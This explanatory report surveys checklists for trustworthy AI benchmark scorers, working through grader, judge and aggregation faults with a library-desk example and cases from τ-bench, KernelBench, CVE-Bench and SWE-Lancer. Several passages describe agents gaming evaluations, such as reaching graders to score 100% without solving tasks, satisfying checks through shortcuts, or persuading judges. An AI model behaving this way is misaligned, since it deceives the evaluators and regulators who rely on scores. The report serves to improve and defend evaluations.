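# Checklists for Trustworthy AI Benchmarks: What They Require of Scorers and Which Scoring Faults They Miss

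## Scorers, and what a benchmark checklist is for

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, together with a method for turning a system's performance into a number so that people can compare systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. A wrong score can therefore mislead a regulator as well as a customer. Researchers have responded with checklists of conditions a benchmark should meet before anyone believes its results. Many of those conditions concern the scorer, the whole procedure that turns a system's outputs into a reported score.

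### From instruction to score

Suppose a benchmark tests AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools over many steps, on the work of a library desk. In one task, the agent's instruction is to renew the loan on a reader's atlas until 14 March, unless somebody else has reserved it, and to send the reader a short message. The agent receives a copy of the library's database and tools for searching and editing it. It looks up the loan, finds no reservation, changes the due date and writes the message. The altered database and the message are the outcome of the task.

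The scorer then takes over. Its grader decides the result of each task by a fixed rule. In the library example, the rule might compare the due date in the database with 14 March, which is a state check. Other graders match strings of text or run tests on a program that the agent has written. No fixed rule can decide whether the message to the reader is clear and courteous, so the benchmark uses a language model, called a judge, instead. The scorer then averages the verdicts over all the tasks. If it keeps separate averages for the database work and the messages, it may also weight and add them to form a single score, called a composite, with 70% for the database, say, and 30% for the messages. The leaderboard shows the composite and usually little else.

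*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to aggregate performance. Including aggregation seems right. It is easy to forget because it involves no AI and perhaps three lines of code, but an error there changes the published number just as an error in the grader does.

Graders were much more common than judges until recently, and may still be. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their tasks, and 17.1% used a judge. Exact matching is a grader that compares the answer with a stored one. The share of papers using judges may well have risen since.

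Exact matching works well enough when the answer is one of four letters. Agents are harder to score for two reasons, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The set-up is complex, because the agent needs an environment and tools as well as a question. The outcome also has no fixed structure. It may be text, code or edited files, so someone has to devise a special method for checking it.

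### Two equivalences

Zhu and colleagues call an agentic evaluation rigorous if and only if two conditions hold. The target capability must be equivalent to task success, and task success must be equivalent to a positive evaluation result. They name these conditions task validity and outcome validity. In symbols, with C for "the system has the capability", S for "the system solved the task" and R for "the scorer reports success":

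- Task validity: C ⇔ S
- Outcome validity: S ⇔ R

If both hold, then C ⇔ R, and a reader may infer the capability from the result. An equivalence is a strong requirement because either of its two implications can fail.

Task validity fails when a system can succeed without the capability the task is meant to test. If the library's editing tool automatically blocks any renewal of a reserved book, an agent that never looks for reservations will do as well as one that checks every time, so the task no longer tests whether agents follow the rule. Zhu and colleagues call this a shortcut. Task validity also fails when a system has the capability but cannot succeed. For example, if the search tool times out, no agent can find the loan, which makes this an impossible task.

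A false pass or a false fail violates outcome validity. A false pass is an unsolved task scored as solved. Suppose the agent renews the atlas until 14 March but, through a careless command, also renews every other book in the library. A grader that checks only the atlas's due date reports success. A false fail is a solved task scored as unsolved. Suppose the agent correctly renews only the atlas, but the database stores the new date with a time attached. A grader that accepts only a date without a time reports failure.

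The two conditions are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Zhu and colleagues discuss τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents in which some requests should be refused, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed those tasks. They present this as a failure of task validity in their introduction, but list it in their detailed findings as a violation of checks on outcome validity. Both readings are defensible. If solving the task means leaving the booking unchanged, the idle agent solved it without any capability. If it means recognising the rule and declining, the agent did not solve it and the grader issued a false pass. The score is misleading either way, but nobody can check either condition until the designer has written down what counts as success.

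How much harm do false passes and false fails do to the final number? A little algebra helps. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a system really solves, *p* the share of its unsolved tasks that the scorer passes, and *f* the share of its solved tasks that the scorer fails. The reported score is then

*r* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*.

With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = *f* = 0.1, the reported score is 0.5, which is correct even though one verdict in ten is wrong. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the grader is accurate. Comparisons between systems are more reliable in one respect. When *p* and *f* are the same for two systems, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − *p* − *f*), so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same as long as *p* + *f* < 1.

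Grading errors can reverse a ranking when the error rates differ between systems, as they will if the grader's mistakes depend on style. Suppose that one agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 and another solves 50. The first agent often adds times to its dates, and the grader fails a fifth of its correct work for that reason. It scores 48 and ranks below the second agent, which scores 50. This is a scorer-robustness gap, a fault that changes scores or rankings for reasons unrelated to the capability tested.

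A benchmark can score every answer correctly without supporting the claim drawn from its scores. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain in which a task stands in for some phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Marking every answer correctly would not settle whether the scores support a claim about logical reasoning in general. Psychologists call the soundness of the whole chain construct validity. The two equivalences of Zhu and colleagues cover the middle of the chain, and the scorer is only part of that middle.

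### Three faults that need different remedies

A brittle grader makes the same scoring error every time. Suppose the library benchmark asks whether a second copy of the atlas exists, and the correct answer is "no". If the grader accepts any reply that contains the letters "no", it will pass "I do not know". Averaging over many runs will not help, because the rule is fixed. But anyone who reads the rule, or tests it on a few replies whose correct verdicts are already known, has a fair chance of finding the fault.

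A judge can give the same output different verdicts on two occasions. For example, it might pass the agent's message "Your atlas is due back on 14 March" as courteous on Monday and fail it as curt on Tuesday. A judge's self-consistency is how often it repeats its verdict on the same output. If the question has a right answer, at least one of two different verdicts must be wrong, though we cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. Courtesy is partly a matter of taste, and for such cases Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that record the variation in people's opinions instead of reducing it to a single label. High self-consistency does not guarantee accuracy either, since a judge that passes every message is perfectly consistent but also passes the messages that should fail.

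A composite score can be wrong even when every score it combines is correct. Suppose the library benchmark scores database work from 0 to 100 and messages from 0 to 1, and its designers intend to weight them 70% and 30%. Agent A earns 80 for the database and 0.2 for its messages, while Agent B earns 79 and 1.0. The script computes 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 56.06 for A and 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 55.6 for B, so A wins. If both components were scored from 0 to 100, A would have 62 and B would have 85.3. Without that rescaling, messages can add at most 0.3 points to the composite instead of 30, so they have almost no effect on the ranking. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind in the ranking formula of a real competition.

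Zhu and colleagues define outcome validity for one task at a time, so checking it can miss the composite fault. In the example just given, both equivalences could hold for every task, and a reviewer who checked them all would find nothing wrong and still publish the wrong winner.

### The checklists

Four recent checklists recur in this report. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew 46 good practices from interviews and the literature, assessed 24 benchmarks against them, and turned them into a checklist for "minimum quality assurance". Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) in July 2025, with one part each for task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published eight recommendations on construct validity, each divided into checklist items. The Agent-Eval Checklist of 2026 has ten requirements.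 Patel and colleagues, who compared their own competition with it, describe it as a minimum bar for trustworthy agent benchmarks.

Benchmark checklists are meant for several kinds of users. Developers can work through the items while building a benchmark, when faults are easiest to fix. Bean and colleagues suggest printing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item, so that readers can decide whether the benchmark suits their needs. Reuel and colleagues propose that regulators could accept a benchmark as proof of compliance only if its developers had completed some or all of the checklist. Regulators would then be relying heavily on the checklist, but Reuel and colleagues say that judging construct validity would presumably take experts in each field and is beyond the scope of their assessment.

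### What an item can require

How much a reader can conclude from a ticked checklist item depends on what the item required. The library's grader, for example, has trouble with dates. A checklist might require a disclosure, such as a statement that the developers never examined how the grader handles unusual date formats. It might instead require a design property, such as converting all dates to one format before comparing them. Or it might require a test result, which the developers could get by having two librarians mark 200 outcomes by hand and publishing how often the grader agreed with them.

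A disclosure item gives the least assurance about the scorer, because a benchmark with a broken grader can satisfy it in full if its developers admit the defect. Disclosures still help, since a reader who knows of a fault can discount the score. Zhu and colleagues accept that developers sometimes cannot remove every flaw, especially when they rely on judges or program tests, and ABC requires developers to discuss the likely effect on the results in those cases.

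A design property can rule out a whole class of faults at once. Two examples are ABC's requirement to isolate the agent from the correct answers and the recommendation by Bean and colleagues to keep some tasks unpublished, so that no model can have trained on them. But such a property rules out faults only to the extent that it is implemented correctly. The library's developers may sincerely report that their grader converts dates while a bug leaves half of them unconverted.

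What matters is how the scorer behaves on real outputs, and test results show this most directly. ABC requires evidence of a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. Bean and colleagues want developers to validate any software that extracts answers from a model's output. But even if the librarians and the grader agreed on all 200 outcomes, and the 200 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the grader version and agents tested. A new agent may produce outcomes unlike any in the sample.

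Real checklist items do not always fit neatly into one category. Under BetterBench's criterion on automatic evaluation, a benchmark earns 10 of 15 points if it has an automatic method but offers no validation of it. It earns all 15 only if the developers describe how they validated the method and what they found. Two-thirds of the credit is therefore for a design property, and the rest depends on a test. ABC's item on judges accepts "documented or experimental evidence", so a developer might satisfy it by citing someone else's study of a similar judge.

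*Automating ML for Science* (2026) evaluates agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. It has an appendix that goes through the three parts of ABC, and it provides examples of all three kinds. The researchers kept the agent away from the held-out test data and had a separate agent compute the scores with standard code, which are design properties. They checked another agent, which looked for gaming of the evaluation, against human judgement, which is a test. They also disclosed their main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

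Total scores hide these differences. Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each ABC item it satisfied, and Reuel and colleagues weighted all their criteria equally within each stage of a benchmark's life. Reuel and colleagues concede that a developer could raise a score by targeting the easy criteria, but they think the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is probably true of the benchmark as a whole, but it is less clear for the scorer, because a benchmark can earn credit under BetterBench for a licence, a contact address and a well-commented codebase even if its grader marks correct answers wrong.

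## What the published checklists require of scorers

ABC covers scoring in more detail than BetterBench or the checklist by Bean and colleagues. It has 43 items: 20 on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. Zhu and colleagues sorted the outcome items by scoring method, so developers need only the groups that match their own scorer. Those 20 items have been renumbered but not reworded since *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, which came from Zhu's research group, the Kang Lab at UIUC.

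Most items can be traced to a source. Zhu and colleagues took some from good practice in existing benchmarks, some from neighbouring fields such as software testing, and some from failures in benchmarks. They also drew on earlier work, including BetterBench and a checklist for code benchmarks that Jialun Cao and colleagues published in January 2025. One item concerns agents that list every possible answer, and its only cited sources are failures in τ-bench and in WebArena, which tests agents on websites. A checklist built this way should be good at catching known faults but is probably less good at catching new ones.

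### Comparing an outcome with a key

The simplest graders compare the agent's output with an answer key, which Zhu and colleagues call the ground truth. Suppose the library benchmark includes the question "When is the atlas due?" and the answer in the key is "14 March". ABC requires the grader to accept equivalent expressions, such as "14/3" (O.a.1), and correct answers with redundant words, such as "It is due on 14 March" (O.a.2).

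Both items prevent false fails, and the obvious way to satisfy them is to loosen the grader, often by using substring matching, which passes any reply that contains the key. ABC has three more items for substring matching, all aimed at preventing false passes. The grader must handle negation (O.b.1), so "It is not due on 14 March" should fail. It must also fail an agent that lists every date in March (O.b.2). The key must be complex enough to prevent guessing (O.b.3), which rules out a plain "yes" or "no".

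Longer reasoning problems are often scored by answer matching. A small program called a parser extracts the agent's final answer and compares it with the key. The task description must specify the answer's format (O.h.1), so a parser can't read only what follows "Answer:" unless the agent was told to write that word. Zhu and colleagues report that the MATH dataset assumes agents will write it without being told. The task must also leave little chance of success by random guessing (O.h.2), so a long calculation should not end in a choice between two options.

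The checklists differ on how to treat format errors. Zhu and colleagues count a breach of a stated format as a true failure. If the instructions specify "14 March", an agent that writes "14/3" has failed the task, and developers need not account for equivalent expressions. Bean and colleagues treat the format as a possible confounder, something that affects the score but is not part of the ability being tested. They require developers to assess its effect, and suggest testing formatting skill separately or allowing the model to try again. For GSM8K, they would let the model answer with a mathematical expression and have the scorer evaluate it, so that arithmetic errors do not hide sound reasoning.

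The difference can be large. If an agent finds the right date in 90 of 100 tasks but breaks the format in 30 of those, it scores 60 under ABC's rule, which doesn't require anyone to report the 30 formatting failures. That score is reasonable if another program has to read the date, because a badly formatted date is then useless, but it is misleading if the developers say they are measuring how well agents search a database.

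State checks raise a different problem because an agent can often complete a task in more than one way. The key must include every state that success can produce (O.g.1). If the task is to book a study room for Tuesday afternoon and rooms 2 and 3 are both free, the key must list both. The grader must also check states that the task should leave alone (O.g.2), so that it catches an agent that was asked to renew an atlas and renewed every other book in the library too. The required state must also be complex enough that a trivial change will not produce it (O.g.3). A grader that checks only for some change in the bookings table would pass an agent that booked a room at random.

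As worded, O.g.1 guards against false fails, but Zhu and colleagues cite it for a fault that produced false passes in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The grader accepted a sign of success that could appear even when the attempt had failed. A reviewer who followed the item's wording might not have looked for this fault.

### Testing a program that the agent wrote

Suppose the library also has agents write a program that calculates fines for overdue books. Unit tests check its individual functions, and end-to-end tests take it through a whole visit, from borrowing a book to paying the fine. For both, ABC requires somebody to verify the tests (O.d.1) and to measure their quality objectively (O.d.2), for example by code coverage, the share of the program that runs during testing. These items rule out tests that never include a book returned on time and so pass a program that fines everybody.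 Coverage is a limited measure, though, because a test can run every line of a program without checking the answer.

Fuzz testing runs the agent's program and a trusted one on many automatically generated inputs and compares the results. ABC requires edge cases (O.e.1), a full range of relevant inputs (O.e.2) and inputs that actually affect the output (O.e.3). Zhu and colleagues illustrate the third requirement with the function relu, which returns zero for every negative number, so testing it on random negative numbers reveals nothing. In the library's case, a program that always answered zero would pass if the generator produced only on-time returns.

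Edge cases need their own checklist item because random inputs often miss them. If a share *q* of inputs triggers a fault, *n* random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A program that mishandles 29 February fails on about one date in 1,461, so a test with 1,000 random dates has about a 50% chance of missing that day.

End-to-end tests must exercise all relevant parts of the program (O.f.1) and must not be "flaky" (O.f.2), which means giving different results for the same program. A test that fails whenever the library's server is slow would violate O.f.2. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, no point for O.f.2 because its tests used fixed time limits. Graders normally repeat their errors, but a flaky test's verdict depends on something other than the code, which is fixed, so it needs repeated runs just as a judge does.

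### Judges and measures of quality

ABC has two items on judges. O.c.1 requires evidence that a judge is accurate, is self-consistent and agrees with people. O.c.2 requires a design that resists adversarial inputs, such as an agent's attempts to persuade the judge to pass bad work. Zhu and colleagues recommend pilot experiments on accuracy and self-consistency because the accuracy of language models as annotators varies between fields. For example, a judge's accuracy in marking summaries of news stories may be a poor guide to its accuracy in marking courtesy at a library desk.

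Some tasks have no correct answer, so the scorer measures quality, as when an agent builds a forecasting model and the benchmark compares it with a baseline. ABC has one item for such tasks (O.i.1), which requires metrics that prevent exploitation. If an agent had to recommend books for a library to buy, and its score were the share of next year's most requested titles that appeared on its list, it could score 100% by recommending every book in print. In explaining the item, Zhu and colleagues instead recommend a metric that correlates strongly with the agent's reasoning process. That correlation would be harder to establish than resistance to exploitation, and a metric could be hard to exploit without it.

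Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on the same questions. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, then built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, not for people who build them. It leaves agentic evaluations largely to other documents, including the paper by Zhu and colleagues, though many of its practices also apply to agents.

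The network says evaluators should validate judges, and automated scoring in general, against human judgements on a representative sample. It also raises the prior question of whether to automate the scoring at all. Automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can score easily, such as whether the library message contains the due date, over whether a reader would find the message helpful.

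One of the network's suggestions is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small human-marked sample to correct a judge's results on a large one. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 5,000 messages, and librarians then mark a random 200 of them. The judge passed 162 of those 200, or 81%, but the librarians pass only 146, or 73%. The judge's pass rate on the sample was therefore 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 80 − 8 = 72%. If the judge wrongly passed 20 of the 200 and wrongly failed 4, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, compared with about 6 for the human marks alone. A judge that made fewer mistakes would reduce the margin further.

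The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests using several judges or several rubrics (written marking criteria) and calculating how far the raters agree. Agreement between different judges doesn't show whether each judge would score the same output the same way twice. The guidance warns about graders that vary from run to run but doesn't require showing a judge the same output again.

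### Checking the scorer from both ends

Some useful checks on scorers lie outside ABC's outcome-validity part. One is an oracle solver (T.9), a program that automatically solves every task. Another is a report of how trivial agents perform (R.13), such as an agent that does nothing. Together they give a cheap test of the whole scorer. In the formula for the reported score, *r* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*, the oracle has *s* = 1, so its score is 1 − *f* and gives the rate of false fails. An agent that solves nothing has *s* = 0, so its score is *p*, the rate of false passes. If the oracle scores 96% and the idle agent scores 7%, the scorer has failed 4% of the correct outputs and passed 7% of the empty ones. (This assumes that no task has inaction as its correct solution, which is the difficulty with τ-bench's refusals.)

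Those rates apply only to the outputs that were scored. If an oracle writes dates exactly as the answer key does, testing with it won't reveal that a grader rejects other formats. An idle agent produces nothing, whereas real agents produce plausible near misses, which are harder to mark. A scorer needs to do well on both the oracle and the idle agent, but these tests leave many outputs between those extremes unchecked.

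BetterBench includes human and random performance levels among its criteria to help readers interpret a score. A developer can calculate and publish the random level without running the scorer, since a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. ABC's trivial agent, by contrast, has to be run through the scorer, so it can reveal a fault there. ABC's item on non-AI baselines (R.12), such as human experts, can do the same if the humans' work goes through the same grader.

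The answer key also needs checking, because even a perfect scoring rule produces wrong verdicts if the key is wrong. ABC requires somebody to verify the key (T.7) and requires that the agent be completely isolated from it (T.5). An agent that can reach the key or the tests may be able to tamper with its own grading. Zhu and colleagues found a flaw of that kind in SWE-Lancer. ABC scores related items separately, so they gave SWE-Lancer one point for describing steps against grader hacking and another for discussing its possible impact, but no point for isolation.

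Reuel and colleagues say that an ideal benchmark withstands attempts to raise its score without improving the capability it measures, but they left this property out of their 46 criteria. They assessed only properties that interviewees agreed on and that an outsider could readily verify, using the developers' own websites, papers and code repositories as evidence. This rule is sensible for comparing 24 benchmarks fairly, but it tends to exclude scorer properties that show up only when somebody tries to break the scorer.

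BetterBench and the checklist by Bean and colleagues both contain measures against contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the benchmark's tasks. BetterBench has criteria on encrypting the tasks or marking them with a unique identifier, and Bean and colleagues require developers to run tests for contamination. These measures protect the meaning of a score more than they protect the scorer, because even a perfect grader will pass a model that has memorised the correct answer.

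The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further on gaming. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the test environment, reading transcripts, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating. Evaluators should also check these scanners against human labels, because they can make the same mistakes as other model judges.

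### From verdicts to a published score

None of ABC's items covers the weights or scales of component scores. Bean and colleagues come closer, because they require developers to identify the sub-components of a phenomenon and measure each separately. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 61.2% defined their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. They accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate, but give no rule for combining the scores. A developer could follow their recommendation to report the library's database and message scores separately and still add them up on mismatched scales.

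BetterBench requires developers to report the metric's floor and ceiling, which might expose the mismatch by accident. If the developers reported them for each component, a reader would see that the database score ran to 100 and the message score to 1. But if they reported them only for the final composite, the reader would see one range and have no reason to suspect a mismatch.

The choice of aggregation method matters even when tasks are scored pass or fail, because evaluators often run a task several times. Suppose Agent A has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt, while Agent B always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The average score over three attempts is about 60 for A and 70 for B. Under pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, A scores about 94 (since 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936) and B still scores 70. Either ranking may be right,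 depending on whether the user can recognise a successful attempt and discard the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to choose an aggregation method that reflects what they want to measure, and to document it.

All three checklists and the network's guidance call for some statement of statistical uncertainty, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reuel and colleagues also suggest, outside their 46 criteria, that a benchmark should reliably detect a 1% improvement. If that means one percentage point, and two systems score near 50% on separate random samples of tasks, each sample needs about 19,000 tasks for a one-point gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. Using the same tasks for both systems reduces the number,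 sometimes greatly.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation. If the grader fails a fifth of a system's correct work, adding tasks will narrow the interval around the wrong score. ABC has separate items for this kind of error. Developers must describe what they did to prevent, find and correct flaws (R.7), discuss the likely effect of flaws they could not avoid (R.8), estimate that effect in numbers (R.9), and give guidance on interpreting the results given these flaws (R.11). For the library benchmark, developers would satisfy R.8 by stating that the grader sometimes rejects valid dates. For R.9, they would need something like a hand-marked sample showing that this lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest sampling when developers don't have the resources to check everything.

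Grading errors also distort other measurements that use the same grades. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the effect on calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure and is right 95% of the time, but the grader fails a tenth of its correct answers. Its measured success rate is 85.5%, so it looks overconfident by 9.5 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. They urged NIST to warn evaluators that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

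### Upkeep

A scorer that worked at release can stop working later. ABC requires a set-up that does not change over time (T.6), which rules out grading against a live website whose owner may redesign it. It also requires measures or plans for updating the tasks (R.4), so that developers do not tune their AI systems to a fixed set. The two items are compatible if each update becomes a new frozen version, but ABC has no item on version numbers. Reuel and colleagues recommend versioning but, as with gaming, leave it out of their criteria. Their maintenance criteria cover whether the code still runs, whether users can report problems and whom they can contact.

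The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific guidance. It recommends complete logs, including those of any judge, and numbered versions that separate bug fixes from design changes. With these, someone who finds a scoring error can trace which results it affected and perhaps rescore them. But ABC, BetterBench and the checklist by Bean and colleagues do not require repeating a judge's validation when the language model behind it changes. The network mentions periodic human review alongside automated scoring, which might catch any resulting errors, depending on how often the review happens.

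### The requirements side by side

The table classifies each document's strongest relevant requirements as disclosure, design or test. Some entries are debatable because the documents do not use these categories.

| Document | Grader correctness | Judge accuracy | Judge self-consistency | Resistance to gaming | Aggregation and weights | Upkeep after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, Zhu and colleagues | Design and test | Test | Test | Design | Absent | Design or disclosure; tasks and set-up only |
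| BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues | Design; test for full marks | Design; test for full marks | Absent | Design; contamination only | Disclosure; metric and range, not weights | Design; test that the code runs |
| Construct-validity checklist, Bean and colleagues | Test; answer extraction only | Test; answer extraction only | Test; answer extraction only | Design and test; contamination only | Design; separate components, no weights | Design; unpublished tasks |
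| Guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Test | Test | Absent | Design and test | Design and disclosure; no weights | Design; versions and logs |

The aggregation column contains no tests. A developer could satisfy every relevant item in all four documents without anyone recalculating a composite score by hand or checking whether different weights change the ranking. Only ABC names judge self-consistency, and the entry for Bean and colleagues in that column depends on how one reads a single word.

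### Three items under a closer reading

A "test" entry can stand for a demanding requirement or a very easy one. ABC's O.c.1 sets no sample size and no minimum for a judge's accuracy, self-consistency or agreement with people. Suppose librarians would pass 900 of 1,000 messages as courteous, and the judge passes all 1,000, including the 100 they would fail. Its accuracy and its agreement with the librarians, which are the same measurement here, are both 90%, and its self-consistency is 100%. A developer could publish those figures and tick the item.

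A common remedy is to correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes a message. Here *o* and *e* are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. A universal threshold would be hard to justify, because an error rate that is harmless when two systems are 30 points apart could invalidate the comparison when they are 2 points apart. But the item could require two error rates instead of one accuracy figure. This judge wrongly fails 0% of the good messages and wrongly passes 100% of the bad ones, and a reader would notice the second figure.

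The closest item in the checklist by Bean and colleagues is "Validate any automated output parsing techniques for accuracy, consistency and bias." Parsing usually means extracting an answer from a longer reply, and their explanation is about language models that do this. The item clearly covers a model that finds "14 March" in a paragraph, but probably not one that decides whether the paragraph is courteous, although the second model's errors may be more frequent and harder to spot. "Consistency" might mean the same result on a second run, or equal treatment of replies in different styles. Another item requires developers to discuss any scoring biases that their error analysis reveals, which would cover some faulty scoring models. But an error analysis usually starts from the tested system's failures, so it is more likely to find false fails than false passes.

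ABC's T.10 has two versions. In the UIUC Kang Lab version, the implementation must be "free of vulnerabilities that could be exploited to pass evaluations". In the main text of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, T.10 is instead about inspecting unusual results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues used the wording about vulnerabilities when they scored benchmarks, and they gave BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, the point because they had found no vulnerabilities.

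A search that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't prove that software has none. A reviewer could give BIRD its point after ten minutes with the code or after a month, and the published assessment would look the same. Inspecting pilot results is a weaker requirement, but a developer can meet it and document the number of runs and the odd results. Inspection would still miss a fault that helped every agent a little on every task, because no result would stand out.

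## Graders that pass wrong answers or fail right ones

A grader is brittle when its verdict depends on a feature of the output that is irrelevant to success. In the library example, the verdict depended on the time stored with a due date. A grader that checks too little is also brittle, because whether it fails bad work depends on where the mistake is.

False passes and false fails need separate treatment, mainly because we can learn almost nothing about one from evidence about the other. A reviewer who re-marks only the runs that passed can find false passes but not false fails, and the reverse is true for a reviewer who re-marks only the failures.

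### Passing without solving anything

Zhu and colleagues tested the idle agent on τ-bench, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. All the tasks it passed were requests that an agent should refuse. Passing the idle agent violates O.b.3, because an empty answer key is easy to guess, and O.g.3, because the required state is trivial to reach. A second agent, which replied with all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Its extra passes came from tasks where the grader only checks that the reply contains a piece of database text, which violates O.b.2.

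An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. It must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, perhaps because it made changes it should have refused to make.

The 38% and 40% that Zhu and colleagues call overestimates are the scores of two agents that nobody would deploy. For a real agent, the overestimate from inaction is the share of tasks it passes by leaving the database unchanged without recognizing that it should refuse. On the airline tasks, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 38 percentage points, and measuring it would require reading the agent's transcripts.

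WebArena has a milder form of the same fault. Its substring matching can pass a response that surrounds the right answer with irrelevant or contradictory material, and Zhu and colleagues again cite O.b.2. They estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4 to 5.2 points, but this range also includes errors by its language-model judge, so it is unclear how much substring matching alone contributes.

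In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The grader is a fuzz test that runs each kernel on arrays of random numbers but never varies the arrays' shape or their layout in memory. A kernel can therefore pass even if it fails on arrays whose numbers are not stored side by side. This violates O.e.1, on edge cases, and O.e.2, on the range of inputs.

To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level and asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws and write tests that would reveal them. They checked those tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project by Robert Lange and colleagues. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported. The design seems sound because the tests were checked by hand, but the kernels all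 came from one project, and another system might make more or fewer mistakes of this kind.

A wider range of inputs would fix KernelBench's trouble with relu, but not the flaw in one of its other tasks, which takes the mean of a softmax. Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*, and a kernel that returns 1/*n* without reading its input is always right. Better fuzz tests can't catch such a kernel, so the developers would have to change the task.

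Zhu and colleagues found that the tampering flaw in SWE-Lancer (T.5) let an agent score 100% without solving any task.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack copies of real web applications with known security holes. In nine of its tasks, the old grader accepted a misleading sign of success, a trace in the database's log.

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the repair, which requires the agent to extract data from a particular database column. This is a much better check because obtaining protected data is the purpose of the attack, and an agent can't easily produce the data without succeeding. Agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 points after the change.

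It is unclear which tasks the 32.5-point figure covers. CVE-Bench has 40 targets, so nine tasks make up 22.5% of it, and failing all nine could lower an overall score by at most 22.5 points. The figure may apply only to the affected tasks. If so, the repair changed the overall score by much less than 32.5 points.

ABC's developers have also been inconsistent about which checklist item the old check violated. The ABC paper cites O.g.1, while their later account of the repair cites O.g.3, which fits better. They probably found the fault because they understood the attack, and chose the item afterwards.

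Pilot runs revealed a second fault. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept succeeding at a relatively complex task. The developers investigated and found that agents could satisfy the grader without attacking the application. They closed the shortcut, which affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10 points. Under ABC's T.10, developers should inspect odd results like this one.

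CVE-Bench may also produce false fails. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that on several targets the grader returned a server error instead of judging the run, and the benchmark recorded the error as a failed attack. Bulanek's company was testing an agent on the benchmark, so it had an interest in the result. It is also unclear whether version 2.0 has the problem. But the mechanism is plausible, and no ABC item covers it. The closest, T.3, is about external services that become unavailable. A grader needs a way to report that it could not judge a run, so that crashes don't lower the score.

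### Right answers that fail

OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software. Some of its graders find the relevant part of a live web page by its internal labels, and those labels change when the site's owner redesigns the page. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by the ABC researchers, describes a site that had removed the label "search-date". The grader still searched for that label, so it failed an agent that had done everything correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. This dependence on live pages violates T.6.

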